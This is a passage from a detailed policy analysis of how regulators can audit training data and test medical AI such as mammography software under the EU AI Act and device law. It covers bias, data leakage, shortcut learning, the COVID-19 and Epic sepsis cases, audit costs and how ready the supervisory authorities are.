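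Dermatologists can grade skin tone from existing photographs, but radiologists cannot tell a woman's ethnicity from a mammogram, so the auditor needs records of it. Leaving ethnicity out of the dataset does not prevent the software from detecting it. Walston and colleagues cite research in which AI identified patients' race from medical images without being trained to.

The GDPR restricts the use of such records because ethnicity and health are among the special categories of personal data it protects most strictly. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to look for bias. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this permission to hospitals and other deployers of high-risk systems, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a deployer's actions can also cause bias.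 They wanted the permission to apply before the high-risk requirements do, so the company can use it now to prepare.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and keep them secure, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
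- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Article 10 will require the company to look for bias, but Article 4a only permits the hospital to do so and expressly creates no duty.

The ban on sharing causes difficulty when the hospital holds the ethnicity records and the company holds the test results. Under the wider permission, a hospital that uses the software can instead run it on its own images, break the results down by ethnicity and send the company only the totals. It is less clear whether a notified body counts as an "other party". Its right of access to the datasets suggests that it may see the data, but Article 4a makes no exception for it. The article also does not help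 where ethnicity was never recorded. Many hospitals never ask about it, and some women will prefer not to answer.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a way to look for badly served groups without such records. They trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Software then sorted 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, using the model's predictions and visual features from a general, non-medical model. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups that the researchers defined by recorded details such as age, race and other illnesses. Pacemakers were typical of one of the clusters with the lowest accuracy. Some clusters remained unexplained, although the collection has more than 80 recorded details.

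The method exaggerates the gaps because the software sorted the images partly by the model's own answers. In one cluster, the model called almost every heart enlarged, so it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but also wrongly flagged 98% of the normal ones. Only this cluster differed significantly from the other images on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, regardless of the cutoff between them. The images come from an extended version of CheXpert, whose labels radiologists often rejected, so some gaps may reflect wrong labels. An auditor could still use such clusters to decide which images an expert should look at next.

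### A representative dataset with the wrong target

A dataset can include every group in the right proportion and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example. It examines software that American health systems used to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offered extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, which insurers record for everyone and which usually rises with illness.

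The researchers compared the scores of Black and White patients at a large hospital with their medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The software had predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The software therefore gave a sick Black patient with low expected costs the same score as a healthier White patient.

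Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software selected for extra help. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this version reduced the disparity by 84%.

Almarie and colleagues cite this case to show the consequences of inadequate representation and of biased algorithms, but it illustrates only biased algorithms. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped, because their costs would have been just as misleading. Measuring accuracy by group against recorded costs would not have exposed the problem either. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a different measure of what the system was meant to assess.

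The mammography archive could have a similar fault. Suppose 60 women from one group have cancer, but 12 never return for a biopsy and the archive records them as healthy. If the software flags most of those 12, the test counts those correct answers as false alarms. The company might then adjust the software to flag fewer women from that group. To prevent this, the acceptance sheet should require sufficient follow-up for each group of women as well as at each hospital. The auditor should also check the "no cancer" labels against the cancer registry separately for each group.

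### Choosing a remedy

When software performs worse for one group, adding more of that group's images to the training data may not close the gap, because balanced data do not guarantee equal performance. In the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, White patients supplied 57% of the test images and Black patients 5%, and the training data probably had a similar mix. Yet the model detected only 43% of the enlarged hearts in White patients, compared with 60% in Black patients. It also raised more false alarms for Black patients, and its AUROC was almost the same for both groups. The model apparently labelled hearts as enlarged more readily in Black patients, so a different cut-off for a positive result might narrow the gap more than extra images would.

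Some images are also harder to read, no matter how many a model has seen. X-rays taken from front to back magnify the outline of the heart, which makes it harder to judge whether the heart is enlarged. They made up 72% of the test images, but the model found only 46% of the enlarged hearts on them. It found 59% on X-rays taken from back to front, which made up 13% of the test images. Outside medicine, Amsterdam rebalanced the data for a welfare model to remove a bias, and a different bias appeared in the pilot.

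This objection shows that the right proportions don't by themselves make a dataset fair, but proportions still matter. Wen and colleagues cite a skin cancer model, trained mostly on images of East Asian patients, that performed worse on White Americans. Testers also can't discover that a model performs worse for a group unless the test data includes that group. Supervisors should therefore treat the mix of patients as a minimum condition and judge the software by its results for each group.

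Collecting more training data from a patient group is worthwhile when the model has seen few examples from that group and its results for the group improve as engineers add more. Engineers can check for improvement with little effort by training the model on half of the group's images, then on all of them. If performance hardly changes, poor results for the group probably have another cause, such as worse labels or harder images.

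Narrowing the intended purpose works faster. If the company excluded women with extremely dense breasts, the software could detect the density on the mammogram and automatically withhold its result. That would protect these women from bad readings but also deny them any benefit from the software. Excluding an ethnic group would not work, because hospitals often do not know which women belong to it and the exclusion would probably be unlawful discrimination.

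Monitoring after sale is the cheapest option for the company and the slowest. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year finds about 120 cancers, about 12 of them in women with extremely dense breasts, so it would need almost 12 years to collect 139 such cases. Fifteen hospitals of that size could together collect them in about nine months, but they would then have to wait for the cancers that the software missed to be found. Monitoring is therefore suitable for refining an estimate of sensitivity after testing has shown that the sensitivity is acceptable. If the company has tested the software on only 24 cancers from a group, it should collect more before sale or leave that group out of the intended purpose until it has.

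## Checking that good test results are not an artefact of the data

A model can score well on a large, representative and correctly labelled test set without learning to recognise cancer. One cause is data leakage. A biopsy often leaves a small metal clip in the breast, so if the archive includes mammograms taken after the biopsy, the model can learn to look for the clip. Another cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that accompanies the disease in the available data, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of the image.

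Suppose a cancer centre supplied 1,000 of the company's 40,000 test examinations, including 180 of the 240 cancers. A model that recognised the centre's scanner and flagged everything from it would find 75% of the cancers and falsely flag only about 2% of the healthy women, without analysing the breast tissue. Nothing on the acceptance sheet rules this out. Several checks can expose such faults, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort.

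### Separating patients and finding copies

The acceptance sheet bars any woman from appearing in both the training and the test data. A company that splits its data by examination breaks this rule, because a woman who attends every two years may have several examinations in the archive. The company then tests the model partly on women whose other examinations were used to train it.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect on 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They trained four kinds of network twice, once with each patient's images kept together and once with the images divided at random. Random division raised balanced accuracy, the average share of each tumour type that a model gets right, by 3 to 5 points. For one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, cutting the apparent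 error rate from 6.1% to 1.8%. Patient overlap may not explain the whole gain, because when the researchers kept the test images fixed and changed only the training images, only one of five planned comparisons showed a clear effect.

The inflation can be much larger. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment on microscope images in which the inflation reached 41 points.

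Comparing patient numbers misses copies supplied under different numbers, such as a mammogram that came from both a hospital and a broker, so the auditor has to compare the images themselves. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, removed overall differences in brightness and contrast, and calculated how closely every test image matched every training image. They found that 28.8% of the test images in the most widely used public collection of brain tumour scans had a near-copy in the training data.

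A common alternative tool reduces each image to a short code for its coarse pattern. In a chest X-ray collection that contained no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates, because chest X-rays all look much alike. Mammograms also look alike, so an auditor should first try any such tool on mammograms known to come from different women.

The brain scan dataset had problems besides the copied images, whose removal from the test changed balanced accuracy by less than one point on average. Of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who also appeared in the training data. They also built a model that used only file properties, such as size, dimensions and compression settings. It distinguished scans with tumours from those without with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, about as well as some of the networks that analysed the images.

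The diagnosis was so closely tied to the source of the image that a high score is poor evidence that a network can recognise tumours. The file test does not prove that the networks used a shortcut, because they never received the file properties. But the test takes only minutes, and an auditor should run it on every dataset.

### Separating hospitals and dates

The company can train a model on five of its six hospitals, test it on the sixth, and repeat this for each hospital. A model that relied on the cancer centre's scanner mark would find few cancers in a hospital without that mark. Before training, the auditor can also count the cancers by hospital, machine and year, and should seek an explanation for any source that supplied almost only cancers or almost none.

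Separating the data by time means training on older examinations and testing on newer ones, which shows whether the software still works well when equipment and practice change. Many women will appear in both periods, so the company must still remove from the test anyone whose earlier images it used for training.

For systems that use patient records, the auditor also has to check the order of events in each record, because the model must be given only information that existed at the time of the prediction. A prescription written after the diagnosis, for example, would reveal the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

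### Hiding the anatomy

If a model can still identify cancer when the breast is covered, it must be using something else. An auditor can train a new model on covered images to learn whether the data contain a usable clue, or run the finished model on covered images to get some indication of whether it uses one. The second result is harder to interpret because the model was never trained on images with a black patch and may respond unpredictably.

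*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment that removed the lungs from chest X-rays. The rest of the image was enough to identify which collection an X-ray came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and to "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

A check that finds no sign of shortcuts is weaker evidence than a check that finds them. *Mask of truth* (2024) found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The performance figures for glaucoma, an eye disease, gave no sign of them, but the paper warns that shortcuts can be better hidden there. It presents masking as a way to assess the risk and says further analysis is needed to settle whether a shortcut exists.

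The auditor can also change one detail of an image and leave the rest alone. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When its developers added one disease, every model they tested also changed its predictions for unrelated diseases. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since diseases often occur together. A test that adds a scanner mark is easier to interpret. If the auditor pastes the cancer centre's mark onto mammograms of healthy women, the software's scores should not change.

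### Testing on images the company has never held

The most demanding check tests the system on images from hospitals that had no part in its development. Someone other than the company should assemble this test set. Of the 61 studies that Roberts and colleagues examined in detail, 13 reported a test on outside data, and in one of those the outside data included the study's own training data.

A better arrangement is for hospitals or a public body to keep the test images. The company hands over a finished model, with the cut-off for a positive result already fixed, and whoever holds the images tests it once. If the company could keep submitting new versions, it could gradually tune the model to the test images without seeing them.

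Two hospitals that each screen 20,000 women a year would supply about 240 cancers in one year, enough for a reasonable estimate of overall sensitivity. But if a "no cancer" label requires two years of follow-up, the images will be at least two years old by the time of the test and will not include any from the newest machines.

### The COVID-19 models of 2020

Early in the pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 and found 2,212. They judged 415 relevant from the titles and abstracts, and 61 of those passed later checks on content and documentation. None of the 61 described a model fit for potential clinical use.

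The choice of patients carried a high or unclear risk of bias in 55 of the 61 studies. Sixteen used a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five as the comparison group, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. Others used what the reviewers called "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from existing collections and published under a new name. One such dataset contained the same collection twice because one of its parts already included another.

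An audit would have found these faults quickly by tracing each image to its source and comparing the patients' ages. But it would have had to examine the combined dataset. The children's collection, which Vangala and colleagues later used as their example of data without duplicates, caused problems only when researchers combined it with images of adults with COVID-19.

An audit of the data would not have found every problem. Of the 215 deep learning papers that the reviewers rejected for poor documentation, 61% did not adequately explain how the researchers chose their final model. The review covered research papers, many of them preprints, so it does not measure the products that hospitals could buy.

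DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed by experiment what such models had learned. They built their first dataset in the usual way, combining X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital (the ChestXray14 collection) with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific papers and websites. Their second dataset was meant to be fairer, with all 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images coming from the region of Valencia in Spain.

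A model trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the second dataset also did well on test images from that dataset and poorly on the first. The researchers then swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between COVID-19-positive and negative images. The predictions shifted with the markers, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted chance of COVID-19.

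A list of sources would have been enough to reject the first dataset, since every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. An auditor who read only the description of the Spanish data might well have approved them, because they came from one region and a shared research team. A count by hospital and date would have shown that the two groups came from different sets of hospitals and different periods, but it took tests on the model to show that it relied on the markers.

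DeGrave and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on an external test alone. Their models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the original and external datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both datasets, a model could use sex to predict the disease and retain some of its performance at the new hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The American company Epic Systems sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour from the hospital's electronic records. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction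 Model* (2021).

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by "predicting" sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

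Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same institution.

| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

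By the last measure, which is the one that matters for an early warning, the model was no better than chance.

A dataset auditor would probably have found this leakage if they had read how the developers defined sepsis and asked when each input entered the record. An auditor who only compared labels with billing records would have found nothing wrong. Even a careful auditor might have struggled to reject the data, because the dispute was partly about definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. An audit also could not have predicted the rate of alerts in Michigan, which was not among the three organisations that supplied the development data.

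Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Counting only predictions made before staff suspected sepsis lowered the new version's AUROC by at most 0.03, so the leakage seems largely gone.

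The new version still needs a test in each hospital. To find 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. With the alert set to find that share of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

### How much testing comes before approval

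In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. Of the 34 trials they found, 12 had led to a journal article, and three had measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life as their main result. They found trials for only three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

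These counts are probably too low. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials those pages left out, and they did not systematically search for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Not every product needs a trial that measures deaths. For software that measures the size of the heart, accuracy may be the right thing to test. The shortage of trials is harder to excuse for software that reads mammograms, because it can change who is called back for a biopsy.

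Two studies have examined whether devices with less evidence behind them have more problems later. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for specialty, year and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

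A later analysis of 903 devices weakens that finding. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, took more device characteristics into account. Before adjustment, their result was similar, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, devices whose public documents gave no information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with a study. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Whether the software came with hardware mattered more, since combined products have more parts that can fail.

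Neither study can show that missing validation causes recalls. A company may have tested its device without publishing the result. A recall is also an uncertain sign of harm, because a careful manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that nobody labelled as recalls. Neither study examined training data, so a supervisor cannot learn from them whether auditing it would prevent recalls or harm.

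### Whether to audit the data or test the product

The case for testing only the finished product is strong, because patients are affected by what the software does and a flawed dataset can still produce a good model. Inspecting training labels also takes time away from testing. Most of the reforms that the American researchers propose focus on testing the finished product. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues want tests on diverse existing data before clearance, then a study of at least 500 people in normal clinical work, and later a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. Those minimums are far too low for breast screening, since 2,000 women would include about 12 cancers.

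The argument for auditing the data is that a product test can have the same faults as the product. If the test uses the same faulty definition of disease, or data from its hospitals contains the same misleading clue, the software will pass despite the fault. An audit can also show why the software did poorly on a test, which the company needs to know before it can fix the model.

| Fault | Audit of the data | Test on new hospitals' images |
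|---|---|---|
| The same women in training and test data | Finds it | Gives an honest score but not the cause |
| Most cancers from one hospital | Finds it by counting | Finds the effect if the new hospitals lack the clue |
| A clue that exists in every hospital | Finds it only if someone recorded the clue | Misses it |
| A misleading definition of the disease | Finds it if the auditor questions the definition | Misses it if the test uses the same definition |
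| Cancers that every hospital overlooked | Misses them without longer follow-up | Misses them without longer follow-up |
| A cut-off that does not suit a new hospital | Misses it | Finds it |
| Radiologists who misuse the output | Misses it | Misses it unless radiologists take part |

The last fault may be among the most important in practice. Ren and colleagues found that the problems most often reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them, and neither clean data nor an accurate model would have prevented those problems.

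Supervisors should do both, but need not put equal effort into each. For every product, they should look for shared patients, count cancers by source, run the file test and check the timing of inputs, because these checks require access to the data but little of a radiologist's time. Radiologists' time is better spent on the labels of the test data, because errors there distort the evidence on which approval depends. A full audit of the training labels can wait until one of those four checks or the external test gives a reason for it. The external test should be compulsory for a product like the mammography reader, because no other check can show how well the software works in a hospital that contributed no data to its development.

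## What a national supervisor needs to run these audits

Under the assumptions below, a full audit of the mammography software would take about 830 hours and cost around 100,000 euros. A supervisor could not spend that much on every product, so it would have to choose which to audit fully. In June 2026, most EU states had not finished appointing the authorities that would make this choice.

### What one audit costs

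Two radiologists who each spend three minutes on each of 1,000 mammograms need 100 hours in total. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the radiologists, like the reviewers in the earlier example, catch 90% of wrong labels and reject 3% of right ones. If they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 61 mammograms. A third radiologist who spends ten minutes on each of those adds about 10 hours.

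Testing the radiologists takes longer than the audit reading. To correct for their mistakes, the supervisor has to mix in about 1,000 labels known to be right and 100 known to be wrong, which adds 123 hours of reading and adjudication. A supervisor that used the same radiologists for several breast screening products could spread these hours over all of them.

| Work | Hours | Assumed rate per hour | Cost |
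|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: reading, adjudication, test of their accuracy | 233 | €150 | €35,000 |
| Lead inspector | 200 | €90 | €18,000 |
| Data engineers: duplicates, sources, registry match, rerunning the model | 160 | €90 | €14,400 |
| Statistician | 80 | €90 | €7,200 |
| Lawyer: permits, contracts, written decision | 60 | €90 | €5,400 |
| Hospital staff: tracing 300 records at 20 minutes each | 100 | €50 | €5,000 |
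| Secure computing and travel | | | €15,000 |
| Total | 833 | | €100,000 |

Only the radiologists' hours come from the earlier calculations. The other hours and all the prices are guesses that a supervisor should replace with its own figures. If radiologists cost twice as much, the total rises to 135,000 euros. The table leaves out the external test on new hospitals' images, which the company should pay for.

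Finding the radiologists may be harder than paying them. Each of the two main readers has to look at 2,100 mammograms, which takes 105 hours, or about three months at one eight-hour day a week.

Audits of small companies may take more of the inspector's time. The AI Act lets these companies submit their technical documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Since July 2026, small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, have had the same right. So the inspector may have to ask companies in both groups for details that a large company would have written down.

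### What a national programme costs

Suppose the hospitals in one country use 200 high-risk AI devices, and the supervisor wants to examine each one every four years, or 50 a year. It could fully audit all 50, or it could run quick checks on all 50 (for shared patients, cancers by source, file properties and the timing of inputs) and fully audit only the ten that worry it most. Assume that the quick checks take 80 hours and cost 10,000 euros per product, and that a full audit includes them.

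| | Full audit of all 50 | Quick checks on 50, full audit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €5.0 million | €1.4 million |
| Hours per year | 41,650 | 11,530 |
| Full-time workers, at 1,500 hours each | 28 | 8 |
| Specialist doctors among them | 8 | 1 or 2 |

Choosing which products to audit fully by risk saves 72% of the money, but some faults go unnoticed. If five of the 50 products have bad labels that only a full audit would reveal, auditing ten products at random would find one on average. Choosing the ten with a good risk ranking would find more, but probably not all five.

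The ranking should reflect how many patients the software affects, how much harm an error does, whether a doctor examines each case independently, and whether the data came through a broker. Notified bodies want better information for the same purpose. In August 2026, RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that a trade group had asked for these bodies to be given access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, to carry out the risk-based oversight proposed in the device reform.

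The supervisor should also choose a few products at random, because otherwise it cannot learn whether its ranking works. This is slow, since two random audits a year would give it only ten results after five years. Even if all ten products passed, up to 26% of the products in the group it drew them from could still be bad.

Countries would save the most by sharing the work. The same mammography software may be sold throughout the EU, and 27 separate full audits of it would cost 2.7 million euros. One authority could instead do the audit and send its findings to the others.

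EU market surveillance law lets member states authorise their supervisors to recover the full cost of their work from companies that break the rules. Taxpayers would still pay for audits that find nothing wrong. A state should not make its supervisor depend on recovered costs, because it would then earn money only when a product failed an audit.

### How ready the authorities are

By 2 August 2025, each member state had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the act, nine states had appointed both as of 17 June 2026. Twelve had done part of the work, such as publishing a bill, and six had appointed neither.

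| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both appointed | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly settled | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither appointed | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Official figures looked worse. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an April version of that list, showed three of the eight still waiting for final national approval. The list was probably out of date, since it left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta. The Commission can take a state to court for failing to appoint an authority.

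Appointing an authority is also much easier than staffing one. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires states to give each authority enough permanently available staff who between them have an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. It sets no minimum number of staff and mentions neither statisticians nor doctors, although the audit above depends on both.

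Member states must review their authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the authorities have enough money and staff. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for hiring and credit scoring start to apply. The Commission must pass the reports to the European AI Board, where the member states meet, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them.

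How a state divides the work affects who can do an audit. Cyprus has given all of it to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland has appointed 15 existing bodies. A medicines agency already knows the device market and can find radiologists more easily than a telecommunications regulator. But 15 bodies can't each employ a good statistician and a data engineer for a handful of audits a year. A state with many authorities needs a technical team that all of them can share.

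The act offers some help at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate one or more testing support structures, which test products and give supervisors independent technical advice, but it sets no deadline. National supervisors can also call on a scientific panel, according to the implementing regulation reproduced by Springlex (2025), though their governments may have to pay the experts' fees. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Much of their work will concern general-purpose models. They could help a supervisor design a sampling plan, but the supervisor will need other people to read the 2,100 mammograms.

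About 50 notified bodies were designated under the MDR in 2025, but the number that can assess medical AI may be lower, because some may not meet the AI Act's conditions on independence and competence. Bundesnetzagentur, the agency due to supervise the act in Germany, says the country plans to extend existing bodies' scope to AI when those bodies apply for it.

The July 2026 amendments should make the count easier. They introduced codes for the products and AI technologies that each newly designated body is competent to assess. They also allow a single application under both the AI Act and product law, if the product law permits one.

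The position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (April 2025) argued that notified bodies and manufacturers already had substantial expertise, and predicted that the difficulties would be administrative and legal. They may have that expertise in quality management and clinical evaluation, but the claim is less convincing for datasets, because device law has never required anyone to estimate the share of wrong labels in an archive.

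### What earlier audits changed

Public bodies have already audited algorithms in other fields, and their experience suggests that finding faults is easier than getting anyone to correct them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, audited nine government algorithms in 2022 using a method it had published the year before. Auditors checked each algorithm for clear responsibility, the quality of the model and data, privacy, and IT security, and considered ethical questions in all four areas. Three met all the basic requirements, but the other six did not, and the risks included poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

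The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms at the end of that year. But when the court surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems, and only 5% of them were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The court reports to parliament and cannot fine a ministry or switch off its software.

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name, which is too inaccurate to check reliably for bias. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part.

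This is a better response than the Dutch court got, but the companies had volunteered, and those with the most to hide had good reason to decline. Accepting a recommendation also does not mean that a company has carried it out. The report left out the companies' names, so employers could not use it to choose between products.

New York City relies on private auditors. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects in each group by sex and ethnicity, and divides it by the share in the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

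Researchers who looked at 391 employers in the law's first year found only 18 audit reports. Outsiders cannot tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law, because employers can decide for themselves that their tool falls outside it, for example on the grounds that a human has enough influence on the final choice.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Operators at the city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The comptroller called for better handling of complaints and more thorough checks.

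Supervisors will have to choose most of their cases themselves, because people harmed by AI often do not know they have reason to complain. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software made the decision. If mammography software misses a woman's cancer, she is even less likely to complain, since she may learn of it two years later and have no reason to suspect the software. The Commission should take this into account, because its page on supervisors calls complaints "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement" of the AI Act.

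### Who should carry out the audit

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State inspectors | No income from the company, but the same government may run the hospitals | Strong legal powers, few data specialists | Limited by small staffs |
| Notified bodies | The company chooses and pays them | Know the devices; experience with datasets varies | Certification under the MDR often takes more than a year |
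| Accredited private auditors | The company usually chooses and pays them | Can specialise, but have few agreed measures to work with | Can add staff when demand rises |

An outside auditor is better than none. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the public does not regard companies' internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely publish the results. They also describe a shortage of standard tools and metrics. Accreditation can't fully make up for that shortage, because an accreditation body needs an agreed method before it can judge whether an auditor applies it well.

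Without such a method, an auditor may favour what is easy to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the act's requirements into tasks for an assessor. Some are controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and the others are tests, which measure how the system behaves. Five of the seven tasks for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. An assessor who followed that list would confirm that a radiologist can override the software, but would not learn how often radiologists do so when it is wrong.

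Companies choosing their auditors is a bigger problem than companies paying them. Device law limits the choice somewhat, since a manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once and must disclose earlier refusals. But the manufacturer can still apply first to the body reputed to be the most lenient.

The July 2026 amendments contain a better arrangement, although it does not cover medical devices. The European Parliament and Council made the Commission responsible for assessing high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. The company still pays for the assessment, but the Commission gives the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf, and the Commission can take the work away at once if the body performs badly.

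Extending this to devices would need new legislation. Until then, the most practical arrangement is for notified bodies to audit every product before sale and for state inspectors to repeat part of the work on a sample, with specialists hired for the purpose. Device law already has authorities review a sample of notified bodies' assessments. If an inspector draws 208 labels from a dataset that a notified body has approved and finds 20 errors, those errors are evidence about the quality of both the company's labelling and the notified body's audit.

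### What an auditor can decide

The verdicts a supervisor can reach depend on whether the product is already on sale. For the mammography software, most of these verdicts are based on medical device law, because the AI Act adds its requirements to the existing device assessment.

| Verdict | Before sale, by the notified body | After sale, by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Certificate under the MDR | No action |
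| Conditions | Further clinical studies after sale (MDR, Article 56) | Corrective action (MDR, Article 95) |
| Narrower purpose | Limit to certain groups of patients (MDR, Article 56) | Restriction on sale (MDR, Article 95) |
| Retraining | Required if the training data fall short (AI Act, Annex VII, point 4.6) | Possible as a corrective action, but no specific rule |
| Refusal or withdrawal | No certificate | Withdrawal from the market or recall from hospitals (MDR, Article 95) |

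When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it issues the certificate and sets any conditions under *Annex VII* of the AI Act itself. The July 2026 amendments confirmed that the annex's retraining rule also applies to medical devices.

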